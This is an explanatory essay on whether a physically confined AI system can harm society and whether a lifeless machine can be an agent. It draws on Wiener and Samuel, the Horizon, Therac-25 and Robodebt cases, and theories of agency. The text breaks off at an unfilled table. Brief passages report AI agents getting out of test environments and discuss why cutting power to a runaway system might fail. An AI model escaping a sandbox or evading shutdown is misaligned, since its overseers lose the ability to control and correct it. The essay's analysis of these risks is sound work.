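# Can a confined machine harm society, and can it be an agent?

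## What is the claim that a confined machine cannot harm us?

People often respond to warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) by claiming that a confined machine cannot harm society. They argue that an AI system is a computer program that is not alive, wants nothing, and cannot leave the building it sits in, so any damage people fear from it must come from somewhere else. Opponents answer that a system that never moves can still act through software, the infrastructure that software operates, and people who follow its output. If they are right, keeping the hardware in one place gives weak protection.

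The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the IBM computer scientist Arthur Samuel argued over a version of this claim in *Science* in 1960. The dispute returned to the newspapers in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". It is hard to say how many people hold the claim. Franzen reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that 64% of roughly 2,300 respondents to a poll that month thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, though critics have accused the polling firm, Blue Rose Research, of asking leading questions. About a third of respondents did not think so, for whatever reason.

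### The argument in premises

Written out, the claim has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Only a living thing with a will of its own can do harm.
2. Doing harm requires physical reach, such as hands, a vehicle or presence at the scene.
3. AI systems have neither a will nor physical reach.
4. Therefore AI systems cannot harm society.

Harm to society means damage to many people, or to the institutions and services they depend on, whether or not anyone intended it.

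The argument is valid, and it gives two separate reasons why AI systems cannot harm us: they are not alive and so have no will, and they are confined to buildings and so have no physical reach. Either reason is enough if its premises are true, so an objector has to answer both. Showing that lifeless things often do damage answers only the first. The objector still has to show how a machine in a locked hall can reach anyone.

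The will premise also treats several properties as one. An older philosophical essay, *Can Machines Think*, quotes a dictionary definition that contrasts a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will". These properties are separate, so an argument that a computer lacks one does not necessarily show that it lacks the others. Some writers have tied them all to the material a thing is made of. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) records that Watanabe, a contributor to a 1960 conference volume, held that a machine made of protein might be conscious, while one made of vacuum tubes, diodes and transistors could not be expected to be. He added that the protein machine would no longer be a machine, only a man-made animal. On that view, a machine cannot have a mind by definition. Philosophers' theories of agency, the capacity to act as opposed to merely being a cause, differ on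 whether agency involves life or consciousness at all.

A defender can put the premises in a weaker and more plausible form. The defender may grant that lifeless things such as floods cause damage, but argue that people are fairly good at containing it because a thing without a will does not look for ways around their defences. Likewise, a machine without hands may cause trouble at a distance, but somebody on the spot can repair the damage. This version replaces "cannot harm" with "cannot do harm that people are unable to stop", which is much harder to refute with a single counterexample.

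### Where an AI system is

The picture of a machine in a building is accurate but incomplete. A model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs. Training leaves it with a very large set of learned numbers, called its weights, which are stored as files. To run the model, an operator loads those files into the memory of specialised chips. The chips sit in racks in a data centre, a building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections.

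A request comes in over the network as data. The chips combine it with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to produce an output, usually text, which goes back over the network to the sender. If nothing further happened, a person would read the text on a screen and decide what to do about it.

In many systems, developers have now connected the model to tools, which are software it can operate, such as a browser, a command line, a payment service or a robot's controls. The model produces an output in an agreed format that specifies a tool and how to use it. An ordinary program running alongside the model carries out the instruction and returns the result as new input. The model then produces its next output, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call a model set up this way to pursue a task over many steps an AI agent. They use the term to describe the set-up, whether or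 not the model is an agent in the philosophical sense.

Suppose a traveller asks such a system to move a flight to Thursday. One output triggers a search of the timetable. After the list of flights comes back, the next output instructs the airline's booking system to change the ticket, and another pays the difference. The airline's records, the traveller's bank balance and the aircraft's seat plan have all changed, although the chips have not moved. A system's reach is what it can change outside itself, directly or through others. In this example, its reach comes entirely from what the developers connected to the model. They could remove its ability to pay by disconnecting the payment service, or enable it to move boxes by connecting a warehouse robot's controls.

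The machine may also occupy more than one building. An operator can load copies of the same weights in several data centres at once, and the program that runs the tools may run on a different computer from the model, even in another country. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) is a white paper on whether American authorities could stop a runaway system by cutting its electricity. It lists the difficulty of physically locating an AI agent among five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail.

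### Three meanings of "confined"

When people call an AI system confined, they may have any of three conditions in mind.

A machine is physically confined if its hardware stays in one place and has no limbs or vehicle of its own. Practically every large AI system meets this condition, as does a bank's central computer.

A network-isolated machine has no working data connection to outside systems, or only a few permitted ones. The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, where the machine has no physical or wireless connection at all, so data gets in or out only if somebody carries it. A sandbox is a restricted environment inside a computer, where a program should be able to run without affecting anything outside. Software and settings enforce the restrictions, often on a machine that does have a network connection, and they are only as reliable as people have made them. In 2026, AI agents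 got out of some test environments.

Confinement can also mean a limit on what people and other machines do with the outputs. A hospital may let a model suggest a diagnosis but forbid it to order a drug. A chess program's output only moves a chess piece.

A machine can meet any one of these conditions without the others. A laptop on a train with its wireless switched off has network isolation but no physical confinement. A trading computer bolted to a basement floor has physical confinement, but it is useless unless it can send orders to an exchange. A war-planning computer could be fixed in place and have no network connection, yet its outputs would still move armies if a general staff routinely followed its recommendations.

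The popular claim tends to start from physical confinement, which is true and easy to picture, and to conclude that the machine cannot touch anything outside. That conclusion also needs the other two conditions, which concern the machine's connections and what people do with its results, and the location of the hardware settles neither. Steinberg's column for the *Chicago Sun-Times*, *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, shows how natural this step is. He asks for the actual mechanism, which is a fair question, and remarks that data centres swallow water and electricity "but they aren't loading up on bread". He is right about what data centres consume, but when he put his question to Google's chatbot Gemini, the scenarios it gave had little to do with that. They included persuading people, controlling automated laboratories and supply chains, and a breakdown of food distribution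 after society had handed its management to automated systems. Steinberg's answer to most of this was that much the same already happens without AI. That may be so, but it does not show that the machine has no way to affect the food supply.

The premise about the machine's reach becomes far more plausible if we add the missing conditions, that the system is behind an air gap and that there are limits on what anyone may do with its answers. The claim then applies to a machine someone could build, but not to most of the systems people are arguing about, which are connected to networks because their usefulness depends on it.

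### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Wiener was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living organisms and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) grew out of a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959. In it, he set out to refute a view he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that has not gone into it, and therefore people can always interfere with a machine they made. The modern claim is the same, except that it also places the machine inside a building.

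Wiener's first piece of evidence came from checkers. The simplest game-playing machines scored each possible move, using fixed numerical weightings for factors such as the value of the pieces and their mobility, and played the move with the highest score. A learning machine also stopped playing from time to time to recalculate the weightings, using the record of earlier games to find those that best distinguished wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener wrote, such a machine could clearly beat the person who had programmed it. He concluded that it had escaped from its maker's completely effective control. That is a strong phrase for what happened, since the programmer could not predict or match the machine's play but could certainly have switched it off.

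Wiener's argument about the switch is better. He pointed out that to avert a disaster, a person needs both a way to stop the machine and the information that it is time to do so. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he receives no signals about his body's position. If a machine works through its incoming data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

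Nothing in the bottle factory is alive or leaves the premises, and the off switch works throughout. If the story is credible, as it seems to be, it counts against both the will premise and the reach premise, although one owner's bankruptcy does not amount to harm to society. Wiener's larger example was war. He warned that a machine trained on war games might find a policy that wins on points at the cost of national survival, if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country actually wants.

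Wiener's comparison with slavery is a separate argument. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and subservient, but Wiener thought complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible. A clever Greek philosopher owned by a duller Roman must often have controlled his master's actions when he was supposed to be obeying his wishes. The comparison is strong against the reach premise, because the slave was not free to leave but got his way through a man who was. It is much weaker against the will premise, because the Greek had wishes of his own before he met the Roman, and whether a machine has any is the point in dispute.

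Samuel attacked that weak point in "A Refutation", published in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He had written IBM's checkers program and knew how it worked. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces passages in which he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that, rare malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of it which has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to show are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper headline in which IBM experts assured readers that electronic brains were no threat. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial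 Intelligence*, wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

Samuel was very likely right that the machines of 1960 had no will, but a machine without a will can still ruin the owner of the bottle factory. The factory's purpose is entirely its owner's, and everything it produces follows from what he put in, yet the bottles pile up because he did not foresee where his own instruction would lead. Wiener's advice to be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine is the purpose we really desire already assumes that purposes come from people. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" also allow for this problem, since they are steps that follow from the programmer's rules without the programmer having thought of each one. The two men really disagreed about whether people who give a machine its purpose can see the consequences in time to step in, and a proof that the machine has no will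 does not settle that.

Samuel's *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) provides some evidence that Wiener's case never depended on machines having a will. Samuel quotes Wiener writing in 1952 that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will and purpose, only those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel liked this earlier view, but wrote that Wiener later developed an almost paranoid obsession with automation and that his fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. Two decades without the catastrophe Wiener feared are some evidence for Samuel's judgment. But Samuel attributed Wiener's calm in 1952 partly to a belief that computers would always be severely limited, which the following years disproved. The safety record up to 1981 is open to the same objection, because later machines might not share the limits of the machines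 of that time.

### The claim in autumn 2026

Coxon's resignation and the warnings from other insiders that followed drew several rebuttals. President Donald Trump called the fears a "hoax", according to KBC's *Trump says AI safety fears a ‘hoax’*, but did not argue for either premise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in the same week that most AI laboratories have ways of "being able to pull the plug", but that lawmakers might need to require this. Other writers gave differing reasons for their rebuttals.

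The will premise appears in its purest form in an undated newsletter by Briggs, which lists ten reasons not to fear AI. Briggs argues that computers are collections of switches. Nobody would call a computer alive if it ticked once a day, he says, and one that ticks billions of times a second differs only in speed, so it isn't alive either. He says it also has no will or agency, and no chance of posing an "existential" threat. His comparison is a reasonable argument about whether computers are alive but a poor one about whether they are dangerous, because speed is what worried Wiener. If a factory were run by a computer that ticked once a day, its owner would have plenty of time to stop it.

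In *Please Stop It*, published on 11 September with the further heading "AI Is Not Alive", Farrier (2026) objected to journalists who described AI agents involved in hacking as curious or likely to form evil plans. His objection supports part of premise 3, that AI systems have no life or will, but he did not draw the argument's conclusion. In his subtitle, he tells readers to be wary of AI, "but for the right reasons".

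A Plebe's Site's *AI Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post of 16 September, states the reach premise most plainly. The blogger argued that AI has "no hope of controlling the resources it needs" because it cannot make its own chips, refine the materials, dig up the ores or generate its own power. Yet the blogger also allowed that civilisation "could certainly be hammered hard" by cutting off power, fuel and water networks, but thought this unlikely because AI would lose its own electricity too. That argument is about what a machine would have reason to do, and it assumes for the moment that the machine could do it. The blogger also granted that people might do the digging and building for AI, under threat or for money, which would let the machine act physically through them.

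Franzen, a technology journalist writing on 21 September, did not rely on either premise as stated. He expected that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that if it did turn hostile, people would have other powerful AI systems to fight back with. He therefore credited the machine with something very like a will, which he trusted to be good. His main worry was that people might train AI for destructive missions and send it to carry them out.

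Others shared this view. Briggs says that computer models "surely can" pose a threat, because bad people can put them to evil use. An essay in the British magazine Prospect, written in response to the same alarm, calls the risks of AI very real and already evident, and lists disinformation, lost jobs, stolen intellectual property and the disruption of essential internet resources. It argues that talk of a menacing machine distracts attention from the power of the companies that build it. Similar arguments were familiar in Wiener's day. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, published by U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, Robert Fano of MIT said that a computer in irresponsible hands is dangerous in the way a knife is, and that nobody would think of banning knives. Wiener answered "If we let them" when the magazine asked him whether machines could declare war and doom mankind.

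These papers accept that AI systems can harm society but deny that the machine is responsible. This position is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that AI systems cannot harm society, but it gives little reassurance that confinement prevents harm, since a person who deliberately misuses an AI system, or merely gives it a careless instruction, will generally already be outside the building.

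## Does something have to be alive, or mean harm, to do harm?

The first premise is that only a living thing with a will of its own can do harm. Ordinary software tests this better than floods do, because the premise's defenders can simply concede the case of floods. A British accounting system, a radiation machine and an Australian method of calculating welfare debts all helped ruin or end lives, and nobody seriously claims that any of them was alive or wanted anything.

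### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in its British branches in about September 1999. Postmasters, who ran branches under contract, recorded their sales and cash on it. The Post Office held them liable for any shortfall Horizon showed, but sometimes no money was actually missing.

*Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, by the High Court judge Fraser (2019), explains how one such error arose. The Dalmellington bug affected postmasters who sent cash from a main branch to a part-time outlet. If a log-out program had failed to close an earlier process properly, the delivery screen stayed open after the transfer went through, and each further press of Enter recorded the same transfer again. In 2015 a postmaster tried to send £8,000 and pressed Enter three more times, so the accounts recorded £32,000,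 including £24,000 of transfers that never happened.

Fujitsu later found 112 possible cases of the Dalmellington bug over five years. The Post Office or the postmasters had corrected 108 of them at the time, so the bug is better evidence of how false figures arise than of how they harmed people. But the Post Office's barrister pointed out that an outsider could not distinguish the bug from a person entering the transfer twice by mistake. Fraser thought this helped the postmasters' case, because nobody looking at the accounts would see any sign of a software fault. Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 kinds of fault in Horizon between 1999 and 2018, at least five of which had no effect on branch accounts.

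The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the former judge Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses. Some Post Office employees also knew or should have known, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction" that the data were always accurate. Until 2013, the Post Office itself prosecuted postmasters in England and Wales, using Horizon's figures as evidence that money had gone missing. Williams estimated that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 people were prosecuted but not convicted.

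Jacqueline McDonald, who ran a village post office in Oxfordshire, called the helpdesk 256 times about transactions and balancing before auditors arrived in 2008. The Post Office suspended her, asked her for more than £93,000 and prosecuted her. Her barrister advised her to admit theft in the hope of a lighter sentence, and a judge sent her to prison for 18 months. At every step from the figure on the screen to her imprisonment, somebody decided to believe the figure. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

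Families have told the Post Office or the press that 13 people, six of them former postmasters, took their own lives because of false shortfalls. Williams did not have the medical evidence to make a definite finding but did not rule out a causal link "as a real possibility". One of the 13 was Martin Griffiths, a postmaster in Ellesmere Port whose accounts began to show growing shortfalls in about 2009. The helpdesk did not solve the problem, and his parents put all their savings, about £62,000, towards the supposed debts. The Post Office suspended him without pay in 2011, and in July 2013 gave him notice that it was ending his contract. An investigator also held him partly to blame for losses in a robbery in which he had been injured. He died that October, aged 59. The robbery makes it harder to say how much of his despair came from Horizon, but the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry dated the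 decline in his mental health to about the time the shortfalls began.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, harmed patients directly, whereas Horizon's errors harmed people through the actions of others. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. No authority officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson noted in *Medical Devices*, so she and Turner pieced them together from regulators' files, lawsuit depositions and letters.

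The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which required a much more intense electron beam. Feitelson's lecture slides on *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* trace the overdoses to race conditions in how the software read the operator's input. A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first, so whether the same keystrokes were dangerous could depend on how fast the operator typed. The operator had asked for a normal treatment, and nobody chose the dose the patient received.

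People had made the important decisions earlier. The previous model, the Therac-20, had the same software error that Leveson and Turner linked to deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but it also had hardware interlocks, physical safety devices that limited what the error could do. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, did not give the Therac-25 the same protection. The company also let operators correct a typing mistake without re-entering the whole prescription, which saved time but made the machine less safe.

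Other people's decisions after the first overdoses let the danger continue. At a hospital in Yakima, Washington, a woman's skin reddened in parallel stripes after a treatment in December 1985. Leveson and Turner reported that staff kept treating her with the machine, and that nobody acknowledged the malfunction until later accidents made it clear what had happened. The manufacturer was slow to respond, and the hospitals using the machine found the problems themselves and pressed for repairs.

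### Robodebt

Horizon and the Therac-25 had faulty code, but Robodebt did harm even though its arithmetic could be correct. The Australian government ran this scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. It used income averaging, which spreads a person's income evenly over a period, regardless of when they earned it.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 working for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, when she has no job. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, though she earned nothing in 13 of them. The arithmetic is correct, but an official who treats the average as her actual income in each fortnight will wrongly conclude that she claimed benefits while earning, and will demand money she does not owe.

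The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), under Commissioner Catherine Holmes, reported on how this became policy. According to a summary of the commission, officials in the Department of Human Services developed the proposal, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The public was already criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

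By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Eureka Street's *Robodebt* puts the number of people at 526,000 and describes debt collectors harassing them to pay. BBC's *Robodebt* reported that the commission found the policy had led to at least three known suicides and was confident there had been other such tragedies. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* adds that the minister Alan Tudge knew of two deaths that might have been connected but did not review the scheme. The deaths also did not prompt the two departments involved to examine the scheme as a whole.

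### Is it only people using tools?

A defender of the premise can accept all of this and argue that it supports the premise, because people prosecuted the postmasters, left out the interlocks and sent the debt collectors. On this view, the software was their instrument, and when a hammer hurts someone's thumb, we do not usually say it was because the hammer is dangerous. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) similarly argued that computers have no understanding or mental life and that humans "and not smart machines" are the problem. He still saw a serious risk that people would misuse the technology in ways that harm humanity and the planet.

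The AI researcher Walid Saba made the defence more exact in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?* He distinguished things that can cause damage, such as hurricanes, or knives in human hands, from things that are dangerous in their own right. He argued that to be dangerous, a thing must be able to decide on a goal, such as wiping out humanity. It must then plan a series of smaller goals, and know that it has achieved each one before moving to the next. This requires telling true from false, which Saba thought language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could not do. He concluded that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and are harmless on their own. He allowed that we may come to harm if we gullibly trust what they tell us.

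Saba is right that an enemy is a different kind of danger from a hazard such as a storm, because an enemy who is blocked will try another way, as a burglar tries the windows when the front door is locked. But his argument assumes that the goal is to cause harm, and pursuing a harmless goal can also cause harm. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory went bankrupt because the machine did exactly what he wanted for too long. Saba also concludes that language models "can never be harmful", but he had already granted that a thing without intentions can cause damage. He set out to show only that language models are not dangerous in his narrower sense. Whether a machine can have goals and keep track of its progress towards them is a separate question about agency.

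The comparison with a hammer works fairly well for Robodebt, where officials chose the method and kept using it. It works badly for the Therac-25. A hammer goes where its user swings it, but the Therac-25 delivered a dose no one had asked for, even though its operator used it as she was meant to. The people who built the machine were certainly at fault, but they weren't the ones operating it.

### Cause, responsibility and engineering

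The tool defence runs together what caused the harm, who is responsible for it, and whether engineers could have managed the danger.

A common test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. If Horizon had shown the true balances, the Post Office would have had no false shortfalls to prosecute postmasters over, so Horizon was a cause. The Post Office's failure to believe its postmasters was also a cause, because otherwise the false shortfalls would have been only an accounting problem. A cause can meet this test without being alive or meaning harm.

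Being responsible for a harm takes more than causing it. On most accounts, someone is responsible only if they could have known what they were doing and could have done otherwise. Horizon could do neither, so on these accounts it was not responsible. The questions of what caused a harm and who is responsible for it can also be answered at different times. Williams condemned "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals and by the Post Office and Fujitsu as institutions, while leaving open whether Horizon had caused the 13 deaths. In Australia, the royal commission described what Robodebt did to people before the National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), an investigation into six people whom the royal commission had referred to it.

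Engineers can often reduce a danger without settling who is to blame. The interlocks on the Therac-20 limited the damage from a software error that nobody had yet found. Leveson and Turner concluded that safety depends on the whole system in which software runs, since "there will always be another bug". Fixing the Therac-25's flaws as people found them had not made it safe. They also observed that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes about what the software is required to do rather than from coding errors. This description fits Robodebt well.

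Double-entry bookkeeping is the accountant's equivalent of an interlock. It records each transaction in two places, so most mistakes upset the balance and somebody notices. Dr Worden, an expert witness in the Horizon trial, relied on the Post Office's similar process for comparing records of cash sent and received, and said Horizon could easily detect any mismatch. Fraser rejected that evidence because the Dalmellington bug had gone undiscovered for five years.

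These cases give the defender a good argument for the weaker version of the claim, that people can contain the damage done by lifeless things. The dangers were foreseeable, and familiar methods would have prevented much of the harm. Yet *The Therac-25*, Leveson's review written 30 years after the accidents, notes that where hardware backups survive, software often controls them. And no safeguard helps if the people in charge refuse to believe there is a fault. The Robodebt scheme ran for almost three years after the heavy criticism of 2016, and the Post Office resisted complaints about Horizon for far longer. The Post Office spent over £100 million trying to stop postmasters proving their case in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

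### Does blaming the machine let people off?

Some critics object that talk of dangerous machines draws attention away from human responsibility. Dominik Schlienger, a researcher at the University of the Arts Helsinki, holds that a computer is to the brain what a hammer is to the hand, and that AI's harms come from sloppy human thinking. In the university's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*, he says that treating the machine as an agent is "a cop-out from collective responsibility" and suits those who profit from the machine. After the September warnings, Galbraith (2026) asked in *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* whether AI companies should have to deal with the risks they were warning about.

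The worry is reasonable, since a company would rather its customers were angry with an algorithm than with the company. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, accept it but argue that an AI system can have some degree of agency without taking any moral responsibility away from people, just as an employer can be liable for negligently hiring someone who goes on to cause harm. They also reject the idea that developers fully control what their systems do. They warn that if we assume machines cannot be agents, we will not notice when we are handing our own agency over to them. Their notion of agency is deliberately minimal and has nothing to do with consciousness, so a critic like Schlienger could accept much of their practical advice and still dislike the word "agency".

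Horizon also shows the opposite of the critics' mistake. The Post Office blamed people to protect the machine, rather than the other way round. Its prosecutors told courts that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain the missing money, which is very close to the premise that lifeless things do no harm. A little more willingness to call the software dangerous would have helped the postmasters and made it easier to see which managers were at fault.

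Holding people responsible can compensate victims and may deter the next offender. By 30 September 2026, over 14,000 Horizon claimants had received about £1,731 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. But holding people responsible does not reduce the original harm. McDonald was in prison on her daughter's eighteenth birthday and had no contact with her, whether we blame Fujitsu, the Post Office or a line of code. The question of whether a machine can harm society is about how large and how likely the damage is, and knowing that people would be to blame does not settle it.

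A machine that is not alive and has no mind cannot hate anyone or deserve punishment. It can still produce a wrong figure or a lethal dose, and it can go on doing so for years while people attribute its errors to someone else. Whether it can also work around the measures people take against it depends on whether it can pursue a goal, and it may not need to be alive to do that.

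## Can a machine that is not alive be an agent?

Horizon and the Therac-25 caused harm without pursuing any goal. A defender of the first premise can accept this and still argue that a lifeless machine has no goals, so it will never look for a way around people's precautions. That is a claim about agency, and philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about what agency requires.

The question is difficult partly because we can describe one event in several ways. *Between Hammer and Terminator* (Sileno and Zurek, 2023) gives the example that Brutus stabbed, killed or murdered Caesar. "Stabbed" describes the movement, "killed" its result, and "murdered" the purpose behind it. We can say that the Therac-25 killed patients, but not that it murdered them. Theories of agency differ mainly on what a thing must be like to act with a purpose.

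### Agency as self-maintenance

Biological theories are the hardest for a machine to satisfy. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions in 2009:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
- Normativity: things can go well or badly for the system, by standards that come from its own need to keep going.
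- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of what it does to its surroundings, and they do not simply push it about.

Their model case is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism makes its membrane and the chemistry inside, which gives it individuality. Without nutrients it would fall apart, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. It also does the swimming itself. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the patient benefits from the movement but does not perform it, so in that respect the patient is not acting.

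Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that none of the three conditions mentions life. A machine that built and maintained itself, and could fail to do so, might in principle meet them all. So even on this theory, we need a further argument to conclude that a machine is not an agent because it is not alive.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) makes that argument about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The paper finds no individuality, because people build, power and maintain the system. It is also unclear what the individual would be, since the candidates include the text being processed, the trained network and the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs. The paper finds no normativity either, because ChatGPT risks nothing by answering badly and its engineers chose the measure of error used to train it. Developers now train models to check their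 own work, but they still decide what counts as a mistake.

Barandiaran and Almendros thought ChatGPT partly met the asymmetry condition. A bare model does nothing until a user prompts it. Once developers add tools, stored notes and planning, the model's own outputs increasingly determine what it does next. They compared a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and uses notes and photographs to guide himself.

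They conclude that a language model is not an autonomous agent, and call it a "library-that-talks". But they grant that people can give it goals in ordinary language, and that it can partly judge whether the results match. They warn that people who dismiss such systems as mere statistics overlook their real capacities and the risks they pose to society.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, ties agency more closely to life. An organism's basic goal is to go on existing, and that goal follows from the way it continually makes its own parts rather than being given to it by someone else. Jaeger grants that an algorithm can have purposes, and even some autonomy in choosing among tasks. But he argues that it always acts on somebody's behalf, since its goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside". He would replace the term "AI agent" with "algorithm".

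AI systems get their goals from people, but this supports the popular claim less than it seems to. An employee who collects debts for a bank is pursuing the bank's goal, and can still be very inventive about it. Jaeger could answer that the employee also has goals of her own, such as earning a living, while the algorithm has none. That is a good reason to doubt that the algorithm has interests we should respect, but the debtor has to deal with the collector's inventiveness whether or not the collector has its own goals.

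### Agency as acting on intentions

Philosophers of action have usually started from human beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception explains action in terms of intention, and the standard theory adds that an action is intentional when the agent's mental states cause it. A man is acting when he takes an umbrella because he believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, but not when the wind pushes him into a bicycle, even if he meant to fetch the bicycle.

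Having beliefs, desires or intentions is a condition here, though being alive is also not required, and philosophers dispute whether a machine can have these mental states. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, such as taking in information and combining with other states to produce behaviour. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that on this view a language model can comfortably count as an agent, because it draws inferences from something like a model of the world. Opponents distinguish original meaning from derived meaning. A road sign means "stop" only because people use it that way, and opponents argue that a language model's outputs likewise get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text.

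The standard conception also has trouble with simple organisms. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to explain more elementary forms of agency. A bacterium has no intentions, yet something distinguishes its swimming from a dust grain's drifting. If we loosen the conditions for agency to include bacteria, we need some other reason to exclude machines.

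### Agency as a pattern of behaviour

A third group of theorists look at what a system does and leave its inner life aside. The best known is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote *The Intentional Stance* (1987). *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises his view as saying that something is an agent if we can usefully understand its behaviour as trying to achieve an objective. Someone playing against a chess program does far better to assume that it wants to protect its queen than to trace the electrical states of its chips. Assuming that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees is less useful, because we could make the same predictions from knowing that it is a temperature switch.

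Luciano Floridi blames humans and "not smart machines" for the dangers of AI, but he counts some machines as agents. In 2004, he and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders proposed three conditions for agency. A system must be interactive, meaning that it and its environment affect each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside stimulus; and adaptable, meaning that experience can change the rules by which it responds. They added that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the level of detail at which we describe it. Barandiaran and Almendros report that Floridi has since described systems like ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence". They find his approach too liberal because it can count any output as an action.

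Kenton and colleagues offered a definition that experiments can test. An agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%.

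If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, its chance is 30%. The experimenter can then reverse the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and let the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse starts going left, it was going right because of the cheese, but if it keeps going right, it may just have a habit of doing so. The experimenter can also change the ice so that the mouse usually slips to the side it didn't choose, and see whether it learns to choose the side away from the cheese.

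This test rules out things that are useful by accident. A rock that exactly fits a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat would not adapt either if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, and would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most systems that engineers have trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. Training adapts, but the trained program is usually fixed.

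An AI agent built on a language model is a harder case. Its weights are also frozen, but it reads the results of its actions while it works. Suppose an airline's booking system had a fault that swapped the commands for booking and cancelling. An AI agent changing a traveller's flight might receive the wrong confirmation, infer that the commands were swapped, and use them the other way round. We could call this a new policy or part of one fixed policy that includes instructions for surprises. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their classification depends on which variables the modeller includes, so it still requires some judgement.

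Other philosophers allow that machines may have some kinds of agency without having all the kinds that people have, instead of looking for a single dividing line. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Leonard Dung proposed a profile of agency with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Patrick Butlin has argued that reinforcement-learning systems can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thinks those that search ahead through a model of their environment can even act for reasons in some sense.

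### Five cases

The table applies each theory to the same five things. The theorists themselves judged only some of these cases, and the other verdicts come from applying their conditions for agency.

| Theory | Thermostat | Bacterium | Company | Chatbot answering one question | AI agent on a long task |
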